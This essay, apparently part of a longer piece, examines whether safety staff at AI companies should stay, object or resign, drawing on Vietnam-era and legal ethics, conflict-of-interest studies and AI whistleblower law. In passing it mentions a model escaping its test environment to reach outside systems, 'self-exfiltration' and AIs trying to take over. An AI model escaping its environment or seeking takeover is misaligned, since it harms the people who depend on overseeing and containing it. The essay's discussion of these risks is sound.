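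By the 2026 elections, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. After the November vote, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, argued that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, although AI didn't seem to have decided many races. It also said that strong federal legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

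Anthropic's $20 million donation makes this hard to call a victory for outsiders alone. People who left OpenAI founded the company, and it earned the money by selling the technology it wants Congress to regulate. Campaigners who accept such money can reach more voters, but they may hesitate to support a law that would stop Anthropic's next model. Coxon, who had suggested a law like that, had no comparable donor.

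## How does staying affect an insider's judgement and freedom to speak?

Campaigners who take Anthropic's money may hesitate to oppose the company, and the company's employees have more to lose. Yet the case for staying assumes that insiders will keep seeing the danger clearly and speak up when it matters. Arendt warned that people who choose a lesser evil soon forget that it is evil. An American official who watched his colleagues go along with the Vietnam War described in more detail how this can happen.

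### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on East Asia policy at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), he asked why the officials who doubted the war had done so little to stop it.

Part of Thomson's answer was the "effectiveness" trap. Officials value their reputation for being effective above almost anything else, and they use some of it up whenever they oppose the president on something important. So a doubter gives way on one decision to keep influence over the next. The same reasoning applies each time, so the doubter may never speak at all. Thomson noticed that even rich and famous men whose place in history was secure kept quiet, because they didn't want to lose their connection with power. The trap also discourages resignation, since anyone who stays might still prevent a few bad things.

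It sometimes makes sense for insiders to save their influence for a later decision. Suppose an objection would be as likely to succeed in three years as it is now, but each year there is a 25% chance that the insider leaves, loses standing or finds that the company has already settled the matter. The chance of still being able to object after three years is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, so waiting makes sense only if the later decision matters at least 2.4 times as much. Because each model is more powerful than the last, AI insiders can easily believe that it will, and they could keep waiting and never object to anything, even if they were right every time.

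Doubters who did speak had a different problem, which Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate, and they asked for his views from time to time as the war escalated. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had given the case against escalation a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed being called his boss's "favorite dove".

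The White House also used doubters to calm the public, because doubters knew how to talk to critics. One of Thomson's senior colleagues had more than ten years' experience of Indochina, but he spent about three quarters of his time on public relations, including many meetings with outraged Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title.

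Thomson conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. But a safety researcher who objects at every release meeting and never changes a release is in much the same position as Ball. The objections don't make the models safer, and they let executives say truthfully that they heard the other side.

### Should safety staff own shares?

The officials Thomson described were mostly protecting their influence, but AI insiders may also have a lot of money at stake. When Joe Carlsmith explained in 2025 why he was joining Anthropic, where he would help shape and assess Claude's character, a commenter named Adam Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking shares in the company. Scholl thought someone in that job should make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums if they concluded that further training or release was unsafe.

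An Anthropic employee who owned shares replied that these hardly affected their decisions. They had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and couldn't remember thinking about the shares at the time. Another commenter pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders might reasonably worry about this, but thought other pressures were far stronger, such as the views of friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge.

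Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. If Anthropic dropped out of the race, its shareholders could lose a lot of money, and he didn't want this to make him increase the danger. But the shares could pay for large donations, and he said he also cared about his family's security and his own freedom to choose later work. He decided to accept them for now and give them up if he later concluded he should. Meanwhile, he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. But if the shares do distort his judgement, they may also distort his decision about whether to keep them.

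Planning to give the money away doesn't remove the conflict either. One employee explained that relatively early staff who donate up to half their shares get a three-to-one match. Suppose such an employee has $4 million in shares and pledges half, so charities will receive $8 million including the match. If a pause in training cuts the share price by a quarter, and the match falls with it, the employee loses $500,000 and the charities lose $2 million. A generous person might find the charities' loss harder to accept than their own.

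Companies could instead pay safety staff the same total amount in cash, an option Carlsmith mentions. That seems clearly better for people who judge whether a model is safe. If safety staff earned less than everyone else, some researchers who care moderately about safety would probably choose capability work.

Some commenters thought owning shares could make an employee's warning more persuasive. The employee can tell colleagues that a delay would hurt the employee's own shares as well as theirs. This works less well with the public, because many people already think AI companies talk about extinction to promote their products. Giving up the shares, as Jacob Coxon did, is more convincing.

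### Experiments on conflicts of interest

Psychologists have tested whether people can set such interests aside. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of America's four biggest accounting firms five invented cases that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for a potential investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

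The difference is modest, but the two groups differed only in who their imaginary client was. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned bias and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction.

In a second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four. A buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a company, each advised by an agent. The agents then wrote down what they really thought the company was worth, which only the experimenters saw. Agents earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million.

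The agents seem to have believed their own side's case. They suspected they were biased but had little idea how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some could hope for future business. These differences had no significant effect on what the agents privately believed. In a third experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent a fixed fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Agents who had chatted with their client about hobbies and home towns weren't significantly more biased than agents who never met theirs, but both groups still leaned towards their own side.

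So people may become biased simply by having a side. If that is true at AI companies, a safety researcher who refuses shares will still tend to favour the company. But these results don't show that shares are harmless, because the agents had a few dollars at stake rather than millions, and with only about 19 agents on each pay scheme the experimenters could easily have missed a moderate effect. The results also don't confirm the Anthropic employee's view that friends matter more than money, since closeness made no clear difference either.

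Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. An employee who never thinks about their shares can't tell by introspection whether the shares affect their judgement.

Carlsmith was open about his interest, but disclosure doesn't reliably prevent bias. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes a 2005 experiment by Cain and colleagues in which advisers helped people guess the value of a jar of coins, and earned more when the guesses were high. When the advisers' interest was disclosed, they exaggerated even more, and the guessers didn't allow for it enough. In *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?*, experienced valuers leaned further towards their current client after disclosing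 a conflict that favoured that client. One possible reason is that people who have admitted a bias feel they have done their duty.

### Agreements not to criticise

Companies can also use money to silence people directly. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been telling departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel anyone's shares, and Kokotajlo kept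 his. Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Until then, nobody outside could learn much from the silence of people who had left OpenAI. Some were presumably content, and others had signed.

Carlsmith settled the terms for his writing before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he writes specifically about his work there, such as the design of Claude's character. He can publish anything else, including his views on AI risk, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also tells the communications staff informally what he plans to write. If he can't write as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

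These terms are generous by the industry's standards. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that around 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI began to clamp down on what their staff could publish and post online. But Anthropic's right of approval covers the subject about which Carlsmith has the most inside knowledge. He also expected informal pressure, confidential information and busyness to limit what he wrote, which a contract can do little about.

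### Do researchers understate their fears?

Many insiders have no such terms, and some critics think they hide how worried they are. Bagiński and Buteau (2025), in *Safety researchers should take public stance*, argue that staff who would prefer a ban on dangerous AI to the present race should say so publicly, even if they keep working. Buteau reconstructs a conversation he has had with several friends at AI companies. The friend fears losing face with colleagues, and perhaps losing the job, and suggests talking again in a few months, which is the kind of delay Thomson described.

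Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that he didn't support their request because he thought a ban was politically unrealistic. He expected that if he called for one in public, either nobody would notice or he would annoy people at the company and lose influence there. He asked critics to remember that people sometimes just disagree, before concluding that someone has been corrupted. Some insiders plainly aren't hiding any alarm. An OpenAI employee in the same discussion thought the odds of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were "tiny", and felt good about speeding up AI development.

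However, Nanda described how companies limit what the public hears. A researcher who says something inflammatory on a podcast may not get permission to do another. Company communications departments often insist on the right to edit interviews. Researchers can use jargon, such as "self exfiltration" instead of "escape the data center", to make it harder for journalists to write an alarming headline. Nanda thought audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. He admitted that some people might draw the wrong conclusions from his own interviews, but considered this an acceptable downside.

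Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, thought that some researchers can keep their jobs and give interviews only by never saying that they wish the world would stop developing it. He believed these researchers are helping to mislead the public and would do better to resign and explain why. He also believed that if even twelve respected people at one company spoke out, it could become easier for others to do so. Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, had been willing to call for a stop.

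Since then speaking out seems to have become easier. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks still worked at Anthropic after their blunt statements in September 2026, and more than a thousand insiders signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But some of their leaders supported that letter, and unlike the statements Nanda had in mind, it didn't call for a stop. Some insiders probably overestimate the danger of speaking. One former OpenAI employee recalled a time when they hardly minded whether they left the company but were still scared of making anyone angry enough to fire them.

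An insider can also keep a frank opinion without acting on it. One capability researcher at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and said a decades-long global moratorium would be a substantial improvement. They thought their own work was probably still good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence. They might be right, but someone could hold these views for years while contributing exactly what the company would have wanted anyway.

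### Can resistance protect judgement?

Luban claims that staying corrupted neither Lösener's judgement nor Moltke's. This is doubtful in Lösener's case, but Luban's explanation is still useful. He suspects that both men kept their principles partly because they kept acting on them. To speak out, people have to rehearse their arguments and commit themselves in front of others, which makes it embarrassing to back down later. Luban also thinks the men's religious beliefs helped keep their judgement steady.

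This is only a suspicion about two men, and people with firm principles are more likely to resist in the first place. But if Luban is right, the effectiveness trap is worse than Thomson described, because officials who stay silent to keep their influence may also lose the conviction they would need to use it.

Leaving doesn't free anyone from bias. In the second experiment, the buyers' agents, who had reason to want a low figure, were at least as far from the experts' valuation as the sellers' agents. Outside critics have friends who share their fears, donors who pay them to campaign, and audiences who expect alarming forecasts. A critic well known for predicting catastrophe would probably lose followers, and perhaps funding, by saying they were now less worried.

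Bagiński and Buteau would add to this pressure, because they want people worried about AI to be deeply sceptical of the motives of anyone who joins a company without speaking out. One commenter predicted that this norm would push researchers to make statements more extreme than their views. Bagiński and Buteau replied that they didn't want anyone to profess a belief they don't hold. Still, if your friends will doubt your motives until you endorse a ban, you have a social reason to endorse one, just as your colleagues may give you a social reason not to.

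### Signs that an insider's judgement has shifted

Insiders can have good reasons to change their minds, since they see evidence that others don't. Carlsmith reasonably declined to promise that nothing he learned at Anthropic would move him closer to his colleagues' views. But insiders should be able to say what evidence changed their minds, and someone with no stake in the company should find that evidence at least fairly convincing.

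Changes to your estimate of the danger are more worrying if they all go the same way. If the estimate is fair, new evidence should be roughly as likely to raise it as to lower it, so the chance that five revisions in a row would all favour the company is about 1 in 32. The evidence may really have been that reassuring, but someone else should check whether it was.

Another sign is that an insider has stuck with the decision to stay but changed the reason for it. Bagiński and Buteau describe people who join a company with ambitious plans to improve it, and later justify staying only by saying that someone worse would replace them. They suggest asking how surprised you would be if you ended up just getting along with everyone and pushing less hard than you had intended. If you wouldn't be very surprised, you already expect it to happen.

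Insiders can also count the objections they have raised. Someone who can't name anything they have opposed in the past year is probably in the effectiveness trap. They may instead be in George Ball's position if they can name a dozen objections, but all of them got a polite hearing and changed nothing. Insiders can check their spending too, because a researcher with a mortgage they can repay only with company shares is no longer as free to leave as Carlsmith planned to be.

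The way people talk may change before their opinions do. Thomson thought military terms had dulled Washington's sense of what the war was like. He remembered an assistant secretary of state settling how heavily to bomb by saying the "orchestration should be mainly violins", with occasional brass. A researcher who says "self-exfiltration" in an interview may just be avoiding a headline, but one who also says it at home may have stopped picturing what it means.

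## What conditions must be met to justify staying?

Even insiders who still trust their judgement need a stricter standard than "I do more good than harm", because almost anyone can believe that about their own job. After studying Lösener and Moltke, Luban proposed conditions for staying. Two American lawyers, one of whom had faced the choice herself, then added to them.

### Effort, room and allies

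Luban starts with reasons to quit. Officials should leave if they can do no good by staying, or if resigning would do some good, perhaps by inspiring others. They should also leave if the job will corrupt their judgement, or if their presence helps break down the morals of the people around them.

If none of these reasons applies, officials can justify staying only if they keep trying to do some good or prevent some concrete harm. As Luban puts it, "Non-resisters need not apply for exoneration." He points out that resisting is hard because it feels disloyal to colleagues and to one's professional duty. A safety researcher who delays a launch, for example, may spoil months of friends' work.

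Officials' efforts achieve nothing without room for manoeuvre, which Luban thinks depends on having allies, or at least silent sympathisers. Officials can create some room by persuading colleagues or simply causing friction, but not enough if they are entirely alone. In that case they should leave, because staying means taking part in a wrong they can't reduce.

Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for failing another. Someone who objects constantly but has no allies fails, as does a well-connected executive who never objects. The harm also has to be concrete. Moltke could name the order he wanted changed, but an insider who claims to be "improving the safety culture" hasn't named any harm, and nobody could show that the claim was false.

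### A lawyer who met the conditions and regretted staying

Erica Newland (2021), in *A Practitioner's Perspective on Complicity and Lesser Evils*, describes her time at the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department that checks executive orders before the president issues them. She stayed after Donald Trump won the 2016 election because she feared who would replace her. She thinks Luban's questions apply to both Trump's administration and Hitler's, though she doesn't equate the two.

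Newland had a lot of freedom to object or quit because she had no family to support, could easily find other work, and was too obscure for the president to notice. In her first year she sought out troubling assignments so that she could make cruel proposals a little less cruel and more lawful. She argued with her bosses, occasionally yelling at them, and regularly asked herself whether to leave. After about two years she had used up her influence and felt her cynicism turning into numbness, so she left. She now thinks that she and her colleagues should have resigned together early on.

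To explain what went wrong, Newland adds two questions to Luban's conditions. One is how much harder the official could have pushed. Newland's office nominated her for an award for her work on executive orders, and she won it along with a few colleagues, so she clearly could have pushed harder. An official who prevented one bad decision might satisfy Luban, but Newland would also ask about nine others the official could have prevented.

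Newland also asks whether staying helped the regime. By narrowing the orders, she made courts more likely to accept them, and competent lawyers made a chaotic administration look stable and respectable. She thinks this help matters most when a government is weak. In early 2017, many Republicans still distrusted Trump, so he needed skilled officials more than he did later, when he controlled the party.

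This idea is uncomfortable for people who plan to leave once things get really bad. An AI company probably needs its respected safety staff most just after an accident, or while legislators are deciding whether to regulate it. Staying helps the company most at those times, but threatening to leave also gives staff the most influence.

Newland's evidence for this point is fairly weak. She notes that Trump's campaign lacked skilled lawyers when it challenged the 2020 election, and that judges rejected its claims. But the claims were false, so better lawyers might have lost too. We also can't know what would have happened if everyone in her office had left in 2017, because loyalists might soon have replaced them.

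Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, guesses in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, that if everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off. He says himself that he is hardly neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president. But he may well be right that the companies could replace most of the lost skill, though they would find it harder to replace the respectability those people give them.

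### Mitigating a wrong or committing a smaller one

In *A Good and Virtuous Nature May Recoil*, Shannon Prince (2021) doubts that people can separate governments decent enough to serve from wicked ones. An Iroquois professor told Prince that his nation called George Washington "town destroyer" and has given every president since the same title. If decent people could serve only a blameless government, they could never have served an American one. Prince thinks they may serve a government that commits atrocities, but only under certain conditions.

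The good that someone hopes to do by staying must be urgent enough. Prince thinks someone who wanted justice for Native Americans could still have joined Abraham Lincoln's administration to help end slavery. Refusing would be like leaving two people to drown because your canoe has room for only one.

People who stay must also keep enough moral clarity to distinguish mitigating an evil from committing a moderate amount of it. In 1862, after a war with the Dakota in Minnesota, a military commission wanted to hang 303 men, some after five-minute trials. Lincoln ordered a review to find the men guilty of rape, but it found only two. He then widened the search to anyone who had taken part in massacres, and the army hanged 38 men. Lincoln spared 265 lives, but Prince doesn't count this as mitigation, because he could have stopped every execution. She thinks Lösener did mitigate, because he couldn't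 have stopped the persecution altogether.

By this standard, a head of safety who could block a dangerous release but settles for a two-week delay is more like Lincoln than Lösener.

Finally, people must not take part in a government's bad acts in the belief that its good ones cancel them out. Prince draws on the ancient Egyptian belief that the gods weigh a dead person's heart against a feather representing justice, not against the person's good deeds. Someone who joined Lincoln's government to fight slavery could stay and try to soften its policy towards Native Americans, but would have to resign if told to help kill them.

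This condition is hard to reconcile with what Prince says about Lösener. Drafting persecution laws looks like contributing to evil, so by that standard he should have resigned, yet he is her example of someone who successfully mitigated it. AI safety work raises the same difficulty. In the invented example, the researcher's work removed some risk and also added some, so there was no separate bad act to refuse. The condition is more useful when tasks can be separated. Insiders can then ask whether each task would be acceptable on its own, and turn down any that wouldn't be.

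Prince's point that no employer is blameless is also weaker for AI companies than for governments. A country has only one national government, but someone who wants to make AI safer can work for a university, a charity or a regulator instead.

### Questions an insider can answer with evidence

These tests are easy to pass with good intentions alone, but harder if insiders must point to something another person could check.

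| Question | Whose test | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decision did I alter in the past year? | Luban | Messages showing the plan before and after I objected | Thanks for raising the issue |
| What could I have done but didn't? | Newland, Prince | A list of my powers and how often I used each one | "I was saving my influence" |
| Who would back me? | Luban | Colleagues who have already backed an objection openly | Sympathy over lunch |
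| What does the company gain from my name? | Newland | Speeches, job adverts or testimony that mention my team | "Nobody has heard of me" |
| What would I refuse? | Prince | A task I have already turned down | A general feeling of unease |
| What would make me leave? | All three | Written events that someone else has seen | "If it got really bad" |

A year is long enough for the first question, because a leading AI company now releases several models in that time. Insiders also need to ask what would have happened without them. If an executive had already decided to delay a release, the safety researcher who asked for the delay didn't cause it. And if five people argued for the same one-month delay, each can claim to have helped, but their combined effect is still one month.

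Somebody outside the company should review the answers. Newland questioned herself honestly for two years and still reached a conclusion she now rejects. She knew how hard she was fighting inside the office but didn't see how the office's competence made the administration look to outsiders, which a friend who didn't work there might have noticed.

### Why write down a red line?

A red line is an event, chosen in advance, that will lead an insider to resign or refuse to continue. Newland wants law schools to help students identify theirs, which means students would choose them before they have a job to lose. An AI researcher can do the same before accepting an offer, when salary and friendships aren't yet reasons to stay.

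Writing the line down makes it harder to misremember. Sharing it with a friend outside the company means someone will ask about it. Telling a manager can help too, because a company may avoid crossing a line if it knows a valuable employee will leave. But a manager who knows exactly where the line is can stop just short of it.

Red lines tend to move because the danger usually grows in small steps. Suppose a researcher resolves to leave if models become twice as dangerous as they are today. Each new model is 10% more dangerous than the one before, and the researcher compares only those two. After eight models the danger has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), but no single release looked like a reason to leave. The researcher should have compared each model with the one that existed when they drew the line.

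Companies sometimes move a line because they drew it in the wrong place. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind scaling policies like Anthropic's, says in the 80,000 Hours interview that some of the commitments companies made in them turned out not to make sense. For example, companies promised strong security partly to stop a lone bioterrorist from stealing a model, but anyone with the resources to steal and run one would probably have easier options. The policies' designers had expected companies to revise them, and Karnofsky was surprised that people treated revisions as a betrayal. He also thinks some companies sincerely made promises that they wouldn't have kept.

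### Why Karnofsky won't name a threshold

When the interviewer asked for questions on Twitter, the most popular by far was at what level of capability Anthropic would stop developing advanced AI. Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for the company, said he wouldn't choose a capability threshold. He sees no good reason to pause, even for an extremely capable AI, if there is a strong enough case that it isn't trying to take over and will do more good than harm. He would say "I don't want to be a part of this" if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to.

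The middle case is an AI that might be able to take over and might want to. Karnofsky's decision would then depend on what a pause could accomplish. An announcement that Anthropic was stopping might persuade governments to regulate or other companies to stop too, or everyone might laugh at the "safety doomers" and keep racing. He would ask policy staff and people with contacts at other companies which was more likely. He doesn't think he can settle the decision in advance by naming a test that a model must not pass.

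Karnofsky is right that capability alone is a poor trigger, since the danger also depends on the model's goals and how well people can contain it. But most insiders will probably have to decide while the danger is uncertain, and his approach gives them no fixed threshold for that case. They would have to forecast the political reaction to stopping, and people who want to keep their jobs have a motive to forecast that stopping would be useless. Karnofsky was also discussing when a company should pause, but an employee can refuse to help build something without first working out whether the company's rivals would stop.

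Insiders could instead tie most of their red lines to the company's conduct. A researcher might resolve to resign if a manager tells them to change a safety finding, if the company misleads a regulator, or if it starts a training run it publicly promised to postpone. These events are fairly easy to recognise and require no forecast.

Lines about conduct won't help if everyone behaves honourably but the model is still dangerous. For that case, the researcher could choose worrying test results after which they would stop work for a fortnight and review their position with someone outside the company. They could also commit to changing a line only in writing, with reasons, and never during a release it might apply to.

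### Objecting openly and obstructing in secret

Insiders who stay to resist must also decide what kinds of resistance are acceptable. The easiest to justify is open objection, in which an insider tells the people in charge that they are making a mistake and why. If the insider puts the dissent on record, as Moltke did, a director or investigator can later see what the leaders knew. An insider can also refuse particular tasks and accept the consequences for their career, or lawfully take a warning to a body entitled to hear it, such as a regulator.

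Covert obstruction means pretending to cooperate while working against the project, for example by spoiling a training run or falsifying a test. Newland quotes the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes, who defended a mild form of it in 2016. Wittes saw an honourable place for officials who carried out destructive policies in a "minimally effective" way.

The main objection to covert obstruction is that nobody can correct a saboteur who is wrong. Someone who objects openly has to persuade someone else, and colleagues can point out errors in the argument. A saboteur imposes their own estimate of the danger on everyone else, which is much what critics accuse AI companies of doing.

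Sabotage would also tend to defeat its own purpose. Luban imagines an official who sees that sabotage would soon get them fired and force their colleagues to choose between defending and disowning them. At an AI company, a falsified test could hide a real danger, and a fault planted in a model could have unforeseen effects. If the company found out, it would probably restrict everyone who shared the saboteur's worries, and a safety team that lost its access this way could do less than before.

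Secrecy can still be justified in some circumstances. Moltke ran a secret resistance group under a government that was committing mass murder and executed its opponents. AI employees can object, resign and speak in public, so sabotage would be justified only if the saboteur knew that a catastrophe was close and that no open method could prevent it. It's hard to see how one employee could be sure enough of both.

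Open dissent can still endanger an employee's job. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may stay silent for fear of being fired.

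### What protection do whistleblowers have?

In December 2026 a whistleblower's protection depends a great deal on where they work and what they report.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic risk to the public. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report that a company has broken SB 53. But it covers only staff whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't protect them if they go to a journalist.

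Someone who fears human extinction easily meets the threshold of 50 deaths, but still needs reasonable grounds for the fear. The threshold is harder to meet for warnings about smaller dangers. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model might escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, and had told a government body. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. Most other states, though not New York, protect only people who report illegal acts.

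European law is broader in some ways. A 2019 directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Workers can go straight to the authorities, and they can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. If an employer then dismisses them, it has to prove that it had another reason. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful models, so a warning about a dangerous model is more likely to describe a breach of the law in the EU than in most of the United States. But the directive probably gives little protection to a researcher whose employer is based in San Francisco.

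The United States has no federal law of this kind for private AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed one, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has done nothing illegal. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration through contracts signed in advance. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical measure as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the amendment because it also covers contractors. The defence bill was still before Congress at the start of December.

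Even campaigners for AI safety don't always make whistleblower protection a top priority. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups sent Senate leaders a letter setting out the minimum they expected from a federal AI law (ARI, 2026). The letter mentioned whistleblower protection only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

Congress could also weaken the existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's whistleblower rules survive, so an insider should talk to a lawyer before relying on them.

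### Leaving quietly or in public

If staying fails the tests, the insider has to decide how to leave. When someone leaves quietly, the company loses their work and, if they are well known, some of its respectability. Leaving quietly also preserves friendships and references, and former colleagues may keep talking to someone who hasn't embarrassed them. But if nobody knows the reason, the company can describe the departure however it likes, as Rotblat found.

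Legislators and other employees may learn something new from a public exit. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a Semafor report about a bipartisan AI safety bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on. Sources familiar with the talks said that Jacob Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill. This is the most direct evidence so far that a resignation has influenced legislation, but it calls for caution because the sources were anonymous, they spoke two days after Coxon resigned, and Congress was already alarmed by that summer's cyberattacks. Senators may also find it easier to credit a brave young researcher than months of lobbying.

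A public exit makes most sense for someone who can lawfully reveal something specific that others don't know. Someone who leaves because of exhaustion or a disagreement about a matter of degree may have little to add to what people who left earlier have said.

People who leave don't have to speak out on their last day. When Newland left, she thanked the colleagues she trusted for staying, and told others to stay if they felt they were making a difference. Shortly afterwards she wrote about her experience in the Washington Post. She also thinks law schools could make leaving easier by paying part of a leaver's salary for a while, and employers could help by promising not to mark applicants down for a bad reference from a boss they had defied. Charities that want AI employees to speak out could offer similar help.

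### Three invented employees

The tests are easier to compare when applied to particular people. These three employees all think there is a serious chance their company's technology will replace humanity.

The pretraining engineer made training 5% cheaper this year. The engineer worries about the danger and gives a third of their salary to AI safety charities, but has never raised the concern at work.

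The safety lead can hold any release for up to 30 days. This year the lead delayed two of the six releases by 20 days each, and engineers used each delay to fix a gap in the monitoring. The head of security and one director openly support the lead. Meanwhile, the company's executives keep mentioning the lead's team to senators who are considering a strict new law.

The policy adviser has written eleven memos in 18 months, most of them urging the company to support compulsory outside testing. Executives have thanked the adviser for every memo and followed none of them, but they like to send the adviser to meetings with worried legislators.

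| Test | Engineer | Safety lead | Policy adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps trying to prevent concrete harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has room and allies | Untested | Yes | No |
| Has used the available room | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Avoids making room for the company | No | No | No |
| Has an urgent good to do there | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigates the wrong and doesn't just commit less of it | No | In most cases | Yes |
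| Doesn't use good acts to cancel bad ones | No | Yes | Yes |

The engineer fails nearly all of these conditions. The donations may do a lot of good, but Prince rules out offsets of this kind. The engineer could reply that this company is more careful than its rivals and that the world is safer if it stays ahead. That might be true, but accepting it means trusting the company's leaders, and the same argument would justify any employee in doing whatever they were told. One solution would be to move to the security team. If the engineer resigns instead, leaving quietly seems adequate unless they know of specific wrongdoing. If they do, they should be careful how they report it, because SB 53's whistleblower protections probably don't cover a pretraining job.

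The tests give the most conflicting results for the safety lead. Luban's conditions clearly favour staying, since the lead has allies and can name two monitoring flaws that engineers fixed because of the delays. Newland's question about making room for the company favours leaving, because senators who trust the lead may be more lenient with the company, and a weak law could do more harm than those two flaws would have.

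The lead also left 140 of a possible 180 days unused. That isn't a fault if the other four models raised no concerns. But suppose one of them produced a strange result that nobody could explain, and the lead allowed the model's release to keep the executives' goodwill. On that release, the lead would have had unused room in Newland's sense and would have behaved like Prince's Lincoln, however well the other delays went.

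The lead may be able to remove much of the conflict without resigning. They could ask the executives to stop using the team's name in lobbying, and offer to tell the senators how often the lead had used the power to delay, including the time they should have used it and didn't. The senators could then judge how much protection the lead provides. If the company agrees, the case for staying is strong. If it forbids the lead from answering senators' questions honestly, it is using the lead's reputation to mislead them, and that would be a good red line.

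Avoiding wrongdoing isn't enough to justify staying. The policy adviser meets all of Prince's conditions and has done everything the role allows, but Luban would say the adviser should leave because none of this has changed anything. Prince would probably agree, since her conditions are meant to add to Luban's. The best argument for staying is that executives may suddenly want the adviser's help after an accident. That does happen, but the adviser should set a date to stop waiting, because waiting indefinitely is another version of the effectiveness trap.

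If the date passes, the adviser has a better reason than most people to leave publicly. As far as confidentiality rules allow, the adviser could tell legislators about eleven specific recommendations and what the company did instead, while Coxon could describe only a general pressure to race. The legislators have already met the adviser and may have taken those meetings as a sign that the company was listening.
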